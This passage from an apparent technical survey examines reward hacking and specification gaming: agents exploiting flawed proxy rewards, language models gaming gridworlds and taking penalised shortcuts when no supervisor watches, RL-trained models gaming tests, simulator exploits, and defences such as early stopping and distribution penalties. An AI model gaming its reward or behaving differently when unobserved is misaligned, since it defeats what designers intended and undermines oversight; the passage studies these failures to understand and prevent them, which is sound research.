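If exploits come from a flawed reward, stronger agents should exploit rewards more, because they are better at finding and using the flaw. If exploits are clumsy attempts at the task, stronger agents should produce fewer of them. If earlier training explains the behaviour, there is no general prediction, because the result depends on what the stronger agent learned.

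The later agent, which cornered the sphere instead of lifting and dropping it, earned more reward under the formula and also came closer to the task as described. This looks like a more capable agent outgrowing an exploit, but it is also consistent with the view that the formula was to blame for the earlier behavior. The formula gives full reward for cornering, so a stronger agent earned more by doing it, and in this task that happened to be what the designers had described.

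Comparing one pair of agents provides little evidence about whether more capable agents exploit rewards more. The two differ in more than capability, because each trained on its own stream of tasks. Two agents are also too few to show how exploitation changes as capability increases. A still stronger agent might discover that it can keep the sphere out of the world with the tag gadget, which would reverse the trend. A proper test needs many agents that differ only in capability, and a true reward to compare with the one they trained on.

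### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this kind. They used four simulated environments:

- Traffic: the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, on a highway with an on-ramp or a bottleneck.
- COVID-19: the agent tightens or loosens social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
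- Blood glucose: every five minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- Riverraid: the agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.

For each environment, the researchers wrote a true reward and at least one proxy, then trained agents on the proxy alone and scored them on both. Some proxies included the right terms but gave them the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with another, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment.

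They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration costs too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes cost too little | Yes | Yes |
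| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health counts too little | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Shooting carries a penalty | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

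The true reward fell in five cases out of nine, and in four of them it fell abruptly at a certain network size.

The clearest case is the on-ramp, where smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. Stopping the car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone drives at 17 metres per second, the average is 17. If it stops and the others drive at 20, the average is 400/21, or about 19, but the passengers in the stopped car never reach their destination. It is a little odd that this took a larger network, since stopping a car requires no skill.

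The other drops are more debatable. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward also penalizes the political damage from strict rules when few people are visibly ill. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is worse for a patient who mainly needs cheap treatment.

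In Riverraid, by contrast, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the game. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

Pan and colleagues checked three other measures of capability. With finer control over the cars' acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More virus testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the smoothness proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had caused no drop with the same kind of flaw in the proxy. So whether more capable agents exploit rewards more can depend on which kind of capability the researchers increase.

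### Sudden changes and attempts to detect them

An abrupt drop is hard to predict from tests on weaker agents. Checking the proxy against the true reward would not have given much warning either, because Pan and colleagues found that the two were usually strongly correlated, even where the true reward later fell.

They therefore tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Each detector compared an unknown policy's choices with those of a trusted policy, usually a small network with decent results, in the same situations. It rated the unknown policy as more suspicious the more their choices differed. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

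The detectors' scores varied widely by task. One detector scored 88.9% on the highway bottleneck but 45.2% on COVID-19. Another scored 88.1% on COVID-19 but 57.1% on one of the merging tasks. Every reported detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The samples were also small. The COVID-19 test had 6 bad policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes only 42 possible pairs.

These detectors measure how much an agent's behavior differs from a trusted policy's, not whether the difference is harmful. If the generation 4 agent were the trusted policy, a detector would probably flag cornering, because that earlier agent would have acted differently in the same situation.

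*SimHack* (2026) simulates how reward hacking will develop under a given training set-up, to predict when it will begin before training starts. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates, and it ranked set-ups by how early the hacking would appear. It is less suited to forecasting exactly how a full training run will go.

### A worked example of over-optimization

Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent gets better at maximizing a proxy.

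Suppose a cleaning robot works for 10 minutes. It earns 1 point of proxy reward per minute of vacuuming and nothing for mopping. Its owner values a minute of vacuuming at 1 and a minute of mopping at 2. At first the robot vacuums for 2 minutes, mops for 3 and stands idle for 5. Training then changes its behaviour in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Stage of training | Vacuuming | Mopping | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
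|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Using up idle time | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| No idle time left | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Replacing mopping | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

While the robot has idle time, it can vacuum more without mopping less, and both the proxy and true rewards rise. Once it has no idle time left, each extra minute of vacuuming takes a minute away from mopping, and the true reward falls by 1. The proxy reward keeps rising, so the change can't be seen from it.

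The same thing happens in the space of counts described earlier, where each policy is a point and each reward is a direction. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. Inside the shape, training moves straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the rewards is small. If the owner valued mopping at only 0.5, the angle would be about 27 degrees instead of 63, and the true reward would keep rising until the end of training.

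Karwowski and colleagues measure the damage by comparing the final policy's true reward with that of the best policy along the way. They scale true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the example, true reward ranges from 0 to 20 before scaling, so a drop of 3 becomes 3/20, or 0.15.

The researchers tested this on small artificial environments such as grids, cliffs and random networks of states, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent cared mostly about immediate reward. The number of states made no clear difference. The rewards were generated at random, so the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often this happens with rewards that people write.

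Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, and stops when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy reward

In the example, the proxy has length 1 and θ is 63 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.89. The gain per unit of distance is 1 while there is idle time and 0.71 afterwards. Training therefore stops at 7 minutes of vacuuming, where the true reward peaks.

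This rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle. If the owner valued mopping at 0.5 and the designer knew only that the angle was at most 63 degrees, training would stop at a true reward of 8.5 instead of continuing to the 10 available at the end.

This theory does not fully apply to the sphere, because Karwowski and colleagues vary how thoroughly an agent optimizes over a fixed set of policies. An agent with a larger network or better motor skills also has new policies to choose from. Some of these may score well under both rewards, as cornering did, and a curve for the old set of policies cannot predict that.

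In other theoretical work, the outcome also depends on the details of the error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimization stays useful if very large errors in the proxy are rare compared with very large true gains, and becomes harmful if such errors are common enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities can still improve on the present.

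### Keeping a capable agent close to familiar behaviour

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally, because human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp forever. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. It has two parts:

- A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions of some base policy, such as a model of human driving.
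- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

This is much less strict than requiring that no change of policy ever raise one return and lower the other. The proxy can be badly wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches. On this account, a stronger agent is dangerous because it is more able to reach those situations.

The proposed remedy is a penalty for leaving familiar territory. The agent maximizes

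proxy return − λ√χ²

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent and the base policy differ in how often they visit each situation and take each action there. It grows steeply when the agent often does something that the base policy rarely did. The theory suggests a λ proportional to √(1 − r²), so a perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty.

A more common method compares only the choices that the two policies would make in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues use the glucose simulation to show how this can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes almost the same choices, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

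They tested the penalty in three of the 2022 environments, in a small gridworld about watering tomatoes, and on a chatbot. The table shows the median true return over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with best χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
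| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Every agent did worse than its base policy without the penalty and better with it. In traffic and glucose control, the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the COVID-19 simulation it achieved only about 16%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

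A later version of the glucose task treats the patient's health as the true reward and uses a proxy that puts more weight on the cost of insulin. Pan and colleagues had assigned the two rewards the opposite way in 2022. Under the later definition, their larger networks were helping the patient, so one of the five drops in true reward depends on whose wishes define that reward.

The penalty also holds back inventive agents. If the generation 4 agent were the base policy for Stop Rolling, standing in a corner for two minutes would be far from its usual behavior, and a strong penalty would push the agent being trained back towards lifting and dropping the sphere.

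### Language models in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the same question with language models. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017. The model reads a grid of characters and moves up, down, left or right. In some worlds, the model trains on an observed reward that differs from a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

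They trained four versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did very badly on both rewards and did not show the gap that appeared later.

In Boat Race, the model earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. Trained models of every size stepped on and off a single arrow instead. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions both reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0.

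Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, where the models find a rewarding trick at once and never try a lap. Their figures suggest a simpler reason: laps may earn barely more than stepping back and forth, which would give a model of any size little reason to prefer them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without training on the task, and its observed reward was 24.

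In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it always. The trained models took it when nobody was watching. The approximate results were:

| Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 14 billion (training unfinished) | 40 | 25 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows at 14 billion parameters, but it does not change in these figures. The hidden reward did improve, from near zero in the two smallest models to about 25 in the largest. Greater capability made the models better at reaching the goal but did not eliminate the exploit.

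Several attempts to fix the problem failed. Crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, nor did showing the model ten past moves instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. A small bonus for random variation had no effect on the exploits, and a large one made the output incoherent.

Size was not the decisive difference among the untrained models either. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which does not reason at length before answering, is as large as the reasoning version that completed laps, but its hidden reward in Boat Race was −9. An instruction to complete laps raised this to 22, still far below the reasoning version's 48.

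These results apply only partly to physical tasks. Stepping back and forth over an arrow resembles lifting and dropping a sphere, since both repeat a small success without completing the task. But a move in a gridworld always works, so the exploit takes no skill. Cornering a sphere or riding a box requires control over contact and momentum, which a weak agent may lack. Physical skill can therefore make exploits possible as well as proper solutions. The gridworlds are better evidence of which behaviour a reward favours than of whether a physical agent can carry it out.

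### Larger models and more training

Other experiments with language models point in different directions, partly because they increase different things.

Larger models often exploit rewards less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using a reward that checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The share of answers that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion and 19.1% at 8 billion, then barely changed, reaching 18.3% at 32 billion. At 32 billion, 54.9% of the answers were still worse than before this training. A reward that compared answers with a reference cut exploitation at that size to 11.9%.

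*SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable models also exploited the visible tests less on long programming tasks, although exploitation grew with program size. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models from 7 to 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader at similar rates, while the larger ones did better by a stricter standard.

More reinforcement learning tends to increase gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training in reasoning. Gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on others. Part of the increase may reflect new ability, because some of the models without this training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer raised the rate of gaming only slightly.

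*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, declines to infer a general effect of model size from exploit rates in different models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. That caution seems right, since "capability" can refer to both size and the results of training, which may affect exploitation differently. A larger model may be able to solve the task honestly and so have less need of a trick, while training on a flawed reward directly strengthens any tricks the model has found.

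### What is missing for robots

No published experiment with robots or 3D agents since 2022 seems to have varied the agent's capability while keeping a flawed reward fixed. The closest experiments follow a single policy through training.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that estimates success from camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the simulator itself checked which drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures did not clearly change.

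Both expectations about stronger agents held here at the same time. At first, the arm mostly failed to open drawers. Training made it better at opening them, but the reward hardly distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement.

The missing experiment would need a measure of capability that the flaw does not distort. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a measure that failed in this way while a simulated humanoid was learning to lift one leg. The training program made the task harder whenever the average error over all joints was low enough. It raised the difficulty at every opportunity, even though the robot kept both feet on the floor and its hip missed the target by 59 degrees, because the other joints were accurate enough to keep the average error low.

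Stop Rolling would be a poor choice for the experiment. By the earlier rough estimates, an agent that throws the sphere and then corners it already earns about 830 of the 900 available timesteps, so a stronger agent could gain at most another 70 by any method. A better test would be a task in which the best exploit and the best honest solution both take skill, but the exploit earns much more.

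## Whether physical exploits work outside the simulator

A simulator only approximates real physics, and an agent trained in one for long enough may come to depend on its errors. Exploits that rely on those errors would stop working on a real robot. But many physical exploits need only gravity and contact, so they could also work outside the simulator, and some of the oldest cases come from experiments that used no simulator.

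### Which exploits depend on wrong physics

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that accompanies Krakovna and colleagues' blog post, contains dozens of cases, many involving simulated bodies. We can sort these by whether the behaviour would still have scored well in a perfect simulator.

| Behaviour | What makes it work | Would it work with correct physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures twitch and travel at unrealistic speeds | Small calculation errors add up | No |
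| Soft robots sink into the floor between timesteps, and the program pushes them out with free energy | The simulator checks for collisions too rarely | No |
| A program for landing aircraft creates forces so large that the simulator records them as zero | Numerical overflow | No |
| Seekers ride on boxes in hide-and-seek | Agents can push themselves along without touching the ground | Not on legs or wheels |
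| Creatures bred for speed grow tall and fall over | Gravity | Yes |
| A pancake-making robot throws the pancake as high as it can, which keeps it off the ground for longer | Gravity | Yes |
| A four-legged robot carries a ball in a hole in its body | Contact | Yes |
| An agent pins a sphere against a wall | Gravity and contact | Yes |

The pancake robot closely resembles an agent that throws a sphere up a slope to keep it off the bottom floor. Both throws use ordinary physics and are worthwhile only because of the reward.

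A few cases are harder to classify. A simulated arm that should have slid a block across a table moved the table instead. A real table would also move if it weren't bolted down, so this may not be a simulation error, though it looks like one. The freeze and tag gadgets in XLand have no real counterpart, but they aren't errors, because the designers included them as rules of a game.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate problems. If the reward rises but the real measure of the task does not, it recommends looking for a loophole in the reward. If the policy does something impossible, it recommends checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour. If a fixed series of actions reproduces it, researchers can study the physics without the learning algorithm.

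### What a real robot would need to pin the ball

Stooke and colleagues worked only in simulation, but we can estimate what cornering would take in reality. Suppose a 50-kilogram robot stands on a 20-degree slope and holds back a 5-kilogram ball. Gravity pulls the ball down the slope with a force of

m g sin θ = 5 × 9.8 × sin 20° ≈ 17 newtons

which is about the weight of a full 1.5-litre bottle. If the ball sits in the notch between the robot and a wall that runs up the slope, the robot has to push partly sideways as well as uphill. Its push is then 17 / cos φ, where φ is the angle between the push and the uphill direction. At 45 degrees this comes to 24 newtons. The force becomes large only if the ball is almost squeezing through the gap.

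The robot also must not slip. To stand on this slope, it needs a coefficient of friction of at least tan 20°, or 0.36. Holding the ball raises the requirement to about 0.40, and rubber on a dry, hard floor usually provides more. So almost any robot that can stand on the slope can hold the ball there.

Getting the ball into the corner would be much harder for a real robot. It would need an arm in place of XLand's beam, and it would have to throw a heavy ball uphill and then step into its path without falling over. The exploit would therefore be harder to learn, but it would still work.

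### Sliding along walls in Habitat

The clearest measurement of an exploit that depends on the simulator comes from Habitat, which simulates indoor spaces for training robots to navigate. When an agent in Habitat walks into a wall, it slides along the wall instead of stopping. Many video games use the same behavior to make movement smoother for human players.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that agents had learned to exploit the unrealistic way they slid along walls in Habitat. An agent near a corner would move forward into the wall and slide around the corner. Habitat measured the distance travelled in each step as a straight line from start to end, which could pass through the wall, so the agent got credit for a shorter path than any robot could follow.

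The researchers tested whether results in Habitat predicted results on a real robot. They set up a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then ran nine trained navigation models in the real room and the simulated one, on five routes per arrangement with three attempts each. There were 405 runs in simulation and 405 on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The real runs took about 40 hours.

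A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. A second measure, SPL, also accounted for how close the path was to the shortest route. For each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the real scores rose in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

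They next tried 22 simulator settings without changing the models, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The simulator matched reality best with no sliding and no movement error.

| | Original settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models that simulation ranked in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

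This is a large improvement, but the figures are imprecise. With only nine models, a rough 95% interval for the success correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 before the adjustment and from 0.41 to 0.97 after it. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the best match on these models in this room, so the match would probably be worse elsewhere. With sliding on, all but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, which left little variation from which to estimate a correlation.

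Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", because the robot's bump sensors make it stop when it touches a wall. Their average results are less dramatic than this description suggests. The table shows the average SPL of the models they trained with and without sliding. The simulated homes are a separate, more cluttered set of test environments.

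| Training | Simulated homes, sliding on | Simulated homes, sliding off | Real robot in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding (3 models) | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Without sliding (6 models) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The models trained with sliding depended on it more. When it was switched off in the simulated homes, they lost 44% of their score, compared with 27% for the models trained without it. But on the real robot they did slightly better on average. The comparison is imperfect, because the models trained without sliding also had random errors added to their movements, and a tidy room with a few boxes may offer few places where sliding would help. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that sliding made the simulator a bad predictor than that training with sliding made worse robots.

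A round robot that pushes against a smooth wall at a shallow angle might well slide along it. It stops because its designers programmed it to do so when its bump sensors detect contact, so a safety rule, and not only physics, explains why it stops.

Sliding is easy to switch off, but Habitat still allows it by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examined the published code of several navigation methods and found that all but one, FGPrompt, switched it off. FGPrompt used the default in both training and testing, which the researchers confirmed by running its code. A simulator exploit can thus persist for years after its discovery when developers keep the default settings.

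### Circuits that evolved in real hardware

Experiments on real hardware can test whether unplanned tricks also occur under real physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex that used no simulated physics. Thompson tried to evolve an electronic circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was a corner of a reconfigurable chip, 10 cells by 10, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to.

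The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured the total output during each burst. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

so a circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The program bred the next 50 strings from the best ones, with random changes, and repeated this for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

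The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected for a bias in the measuring equipment, which gave readings for the two tones that differed by less than 1%. A circuit that copied its input to its output should score zero, since it does not identify which tone is playing. Without the correction, copying circuits earned a small score and evolution got stuck on them. The bias rewarded a useless design even though the physics was real and the circuits worked normally.

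After the correction, the experiment succeeded, and the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Thompson had not given it a clock, and it used only 32 cells, even though each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second and one cycle of the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long. Some of these cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

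The list of specification gaming cases includes this circuit, but it did exactly what Thompson asked, so it is better described as a physical exploit that was not reward hacking. But it depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the experiment. Its output became unsteady at 43°C, with a light bulb beside the chip, and at 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

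A later experiment produced failures of the intended task as well. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio* (2002), describe how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz. The score had two parts:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |)

Here, a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency over 20 measurements in 2 milliseconds, and k is a scaling constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. If f was 60 Hz or lower, only the strength counted.

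Layzell first tried rewarding only genuine oscillation, but random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, so evolution had nothing to select. Rewarding any strong output, even noise, gave evolution a starting point. Half of the 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1% of the target.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and these signals happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had intended the board to be part of the circuit.

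Layzell set the 60 Hz limit so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply would not count as oscillation. This blocked one stray signal in the room, but evolution produced a circuit that used another, which shows how hard it is to anticipate such exploits.

Some of the successful circuits also depended on nearby equipment, and stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighboring bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground, and failed without it. One of the oscillators did not oscillate when the researchers simulated it, even though they included the stray electrical effects they expected.

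Bird and Layzell conclude that a search in simulation can use only the interactions that somebody has programmed, while a search in a real laboratory has no such limit. Moving from simulation to hardware removes the tricks that depend on programming errors, but it also lets the search exploit any physical effect that the simulation left out.

### Robots that drove backwards

Evolved circuits are unusual because they can change their own wiring, but simple robots with fixed bodies have also found unplanned ways to score. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board a Lego robot and gave it two tasks. According to the list of specification gaming cases, one robot was supposed to follow a path by turning left, turning right or going forward, and it earned reward for staying on the path. It learned to alternate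 left and right turns, which moved it slowly backwards along a straight section and let it avoid the bend ahead.

None of the three actions was "reverse", so the backward movement must have come from the way the robot turned. Suppose it turned by running one wheel backwards while the other stood still. If the wheels are 12 centimetres apart, a turn of 10 degrees moves the centre of the robot back by about 1 centimetre. Turning left and then right leaves it facing the same way, about 2 centimetres further back. A designer who thinks of turning only as a change of direction could easily overlook this.

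Rewarding progress along the path would have been best, but the robot's simple sensors could not measure its position, so Vamplew had to add a reward for choosing the forward action. This difficulty is common with real hardware, because a robot can be rewarded only for what somebody can measure. A simulator already stores the position of every object.

The same list includes a story from social media about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner connected it to a neural network that earned reward for speed and lost reward for pressing the bump sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back. The story is only an anecdote, but it is plausible, and it involves a physical robot rather than a simulated one.

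More recently, Luo and colleagues tested whether an exploit can transfer from simulation to reality. They took policies that had learned in simulation to open the wrong drawer for a flawed reward and ran them on a real Franka arm without further training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training with the flawed reward and 10.0% after training with a correct one. Opening a drawer does not depend on a simulator error, so real physics did not prevent the exploit.

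Far fewer exploits have still been reported on real robots than on simulated ones, but this is weak evidence that real robots are safer, because learning by trial and error takes a great many trials. Kadian and colleagues trained each of their models for 500 million steps, which would take a single real robot about 16 years at one step per second. The final XLand agent's training would take more than 800 years at normal speed. Thompson could run 250,000 tests because each took 5 seconds, and the Lego robot had only three actions to choose from, so it had less to explore. A robot that practises for a few hours on hardware has much less opportunity to discover anything unexpected, good or bad.

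### Randomised physics

One defence against exploits that depend on a particular simulator is domain randomisation, which means varying the physics during training. Each episode uses slightly different values for properties such as friction, mass and motor strength, and the agent learns to maximise its average return across these variations.

Suppose a trick earns 900 in the 30% of simulated worlds where it works and 100 in the rest. Its average return is

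0.3 × 900 + 0.7 × 100 = 340

A method that does the task as intended and earns 500 in every world does better than the trick, so training should favour it. If the trick worked in 60% of the worlds, it would earn 580, and training should favour the trick instead. Randomisation therefore helps only if it varies whatever the trick depends on, and varies it enough. Changing friction and mass would not have stopped the seekers from riding boxes, because the simulator would still have moved the agents in the same unrealistic way.

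If an agent has memory and can tell early in an episode which kind of world it is in, it can also use the exploit where it works and the intended method elsewhere. It would then earn an average of 0.3 × 900 + 0.7 × 500 = 620, more than either method earns alone.

Thompson proposed a version of the same defence for real hardware, which was to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score it on its performance across all of them. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly. Thompson thought this could make general solutions easier to evolve than specialised ones, but was not certain it would work, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

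The navigation experiment offers a little evidence that variation helps. Kadian and colleagues trained each of the models without sliding at one of two levels of random movement error. For each of the three camera inputs, the model trained with larger errors did better on the real robot, with an SPL of 0.74 against 0.59, 0.66 against 0.53 and 0.44 against 0.33. There was only one model of each kind, though, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

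Randomising the physics in training does not prevent exploits that work under all the randomised conditions. Bora trained a simulated humanoid on varied terrain with random pushes, and it still crept forward when instructed to stand still. Similarly, a ball pinned in a corner stays there whether it is heavy or light, and extra friction only makes the robot's stance more secure. An agent trained on randomised slopes would probably become better at cornering the ball.

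### Penalties on force and energy

Another common defence is to reduce the reward when the robot uses a lot of energy, moves its joints violently or hits things hard. This helps protect real robots from damage and discourages tricks, such as twitching, that depend on rapid or extreme movements.

The shape of a penalty matters as much as its size. Bora's humanoid received a reward for matching a target speed v that fell away smoothly with the error:

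reward = exp(−v² / 0.25)

when the target was zero. At 0.2 metres per second, this still paid 0.85 out of 1. Near zero the curve is almost flat, so any small advantage from moving, such as easier balance, outweighs the loss. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 × |v|, which rises in a straight line from zero. At 0.02 metres per second, the original reward falls by only 0.0016, while the new penalty costs 0.03. The drift then fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

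A penalty also covers only the movements that somebody thought to include. In one stage of training, Bora left out a penalty on twisting the waist because the settings came from a robot that turned differently. The humanoid then kept its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every timestep. It earned a higher total reward and fell less often than the corrected version, so the problem did not show up in the usual statistics.

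Agents can also find exploits that use little energy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that was rewarded for reaching a target and penalised for large, energy-intensive movements. The researchers added a region where the arm could tamper with its reward, like a button it could hold down. A standard learning algorithm consistently found this exploit when a target lay in the region. In another test, modelled on sensor failures in real legged robots, a hard impact at high speed corrupted the reward by adding a bonus of ten times the contact force. The agent that received this bonus did worse on the original reward than one that did not. A force penalty could have cancelled the bonus only if it rose at least as fast with contact force and relied on a sensor that the impacts did not disturb.

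Some robots cannot measure force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household tasks reports that robots at the company Physical Intelligence insert keys and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, without force sensors. To penalise contact forces, designers of such a robot would first have to estimate them some other way.

For the sphere, an energy penalty would make cornering more attractive, because standing still in a corner uses about as little energy as a robot can. By the earlier estimates, an agent that keeps throwing the sphere and letting it roll back earns about 510 and spends the other 390 timesteps handling it. An agent that throws the sphere and then corners it at timestep 150 earns about 830. With a penalty of 0.5 for every timestep of activity, the first agent would be left with 315 and the second with about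 755.

### Rules that end the episode

Designers often stop an episode when something goes wrong, for example when a robot falls over. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 per timestep can lose up to 100 in future reward this way, which is a strong deterrent even without an explicit penalty.

The effect reverses if the agent expects to lose reward from now on. An agent that loses 1 reward per timestep until it finishes a difficult task may do better by failing at once. In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent similarly killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second.

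A rule of this kind also prevents only the failure it was written to prevent. Bora's humanoid was supposed to lift one leg, but a rule against falling did not help because the robot could avoid falling by keeping both feet on the floor. Kadian and colleagues limited each run to 40 collisions to protect their robot. Runs lasted up to 200 steps, so this limit alone would still have let an agent slide along a wall in one step out of five.

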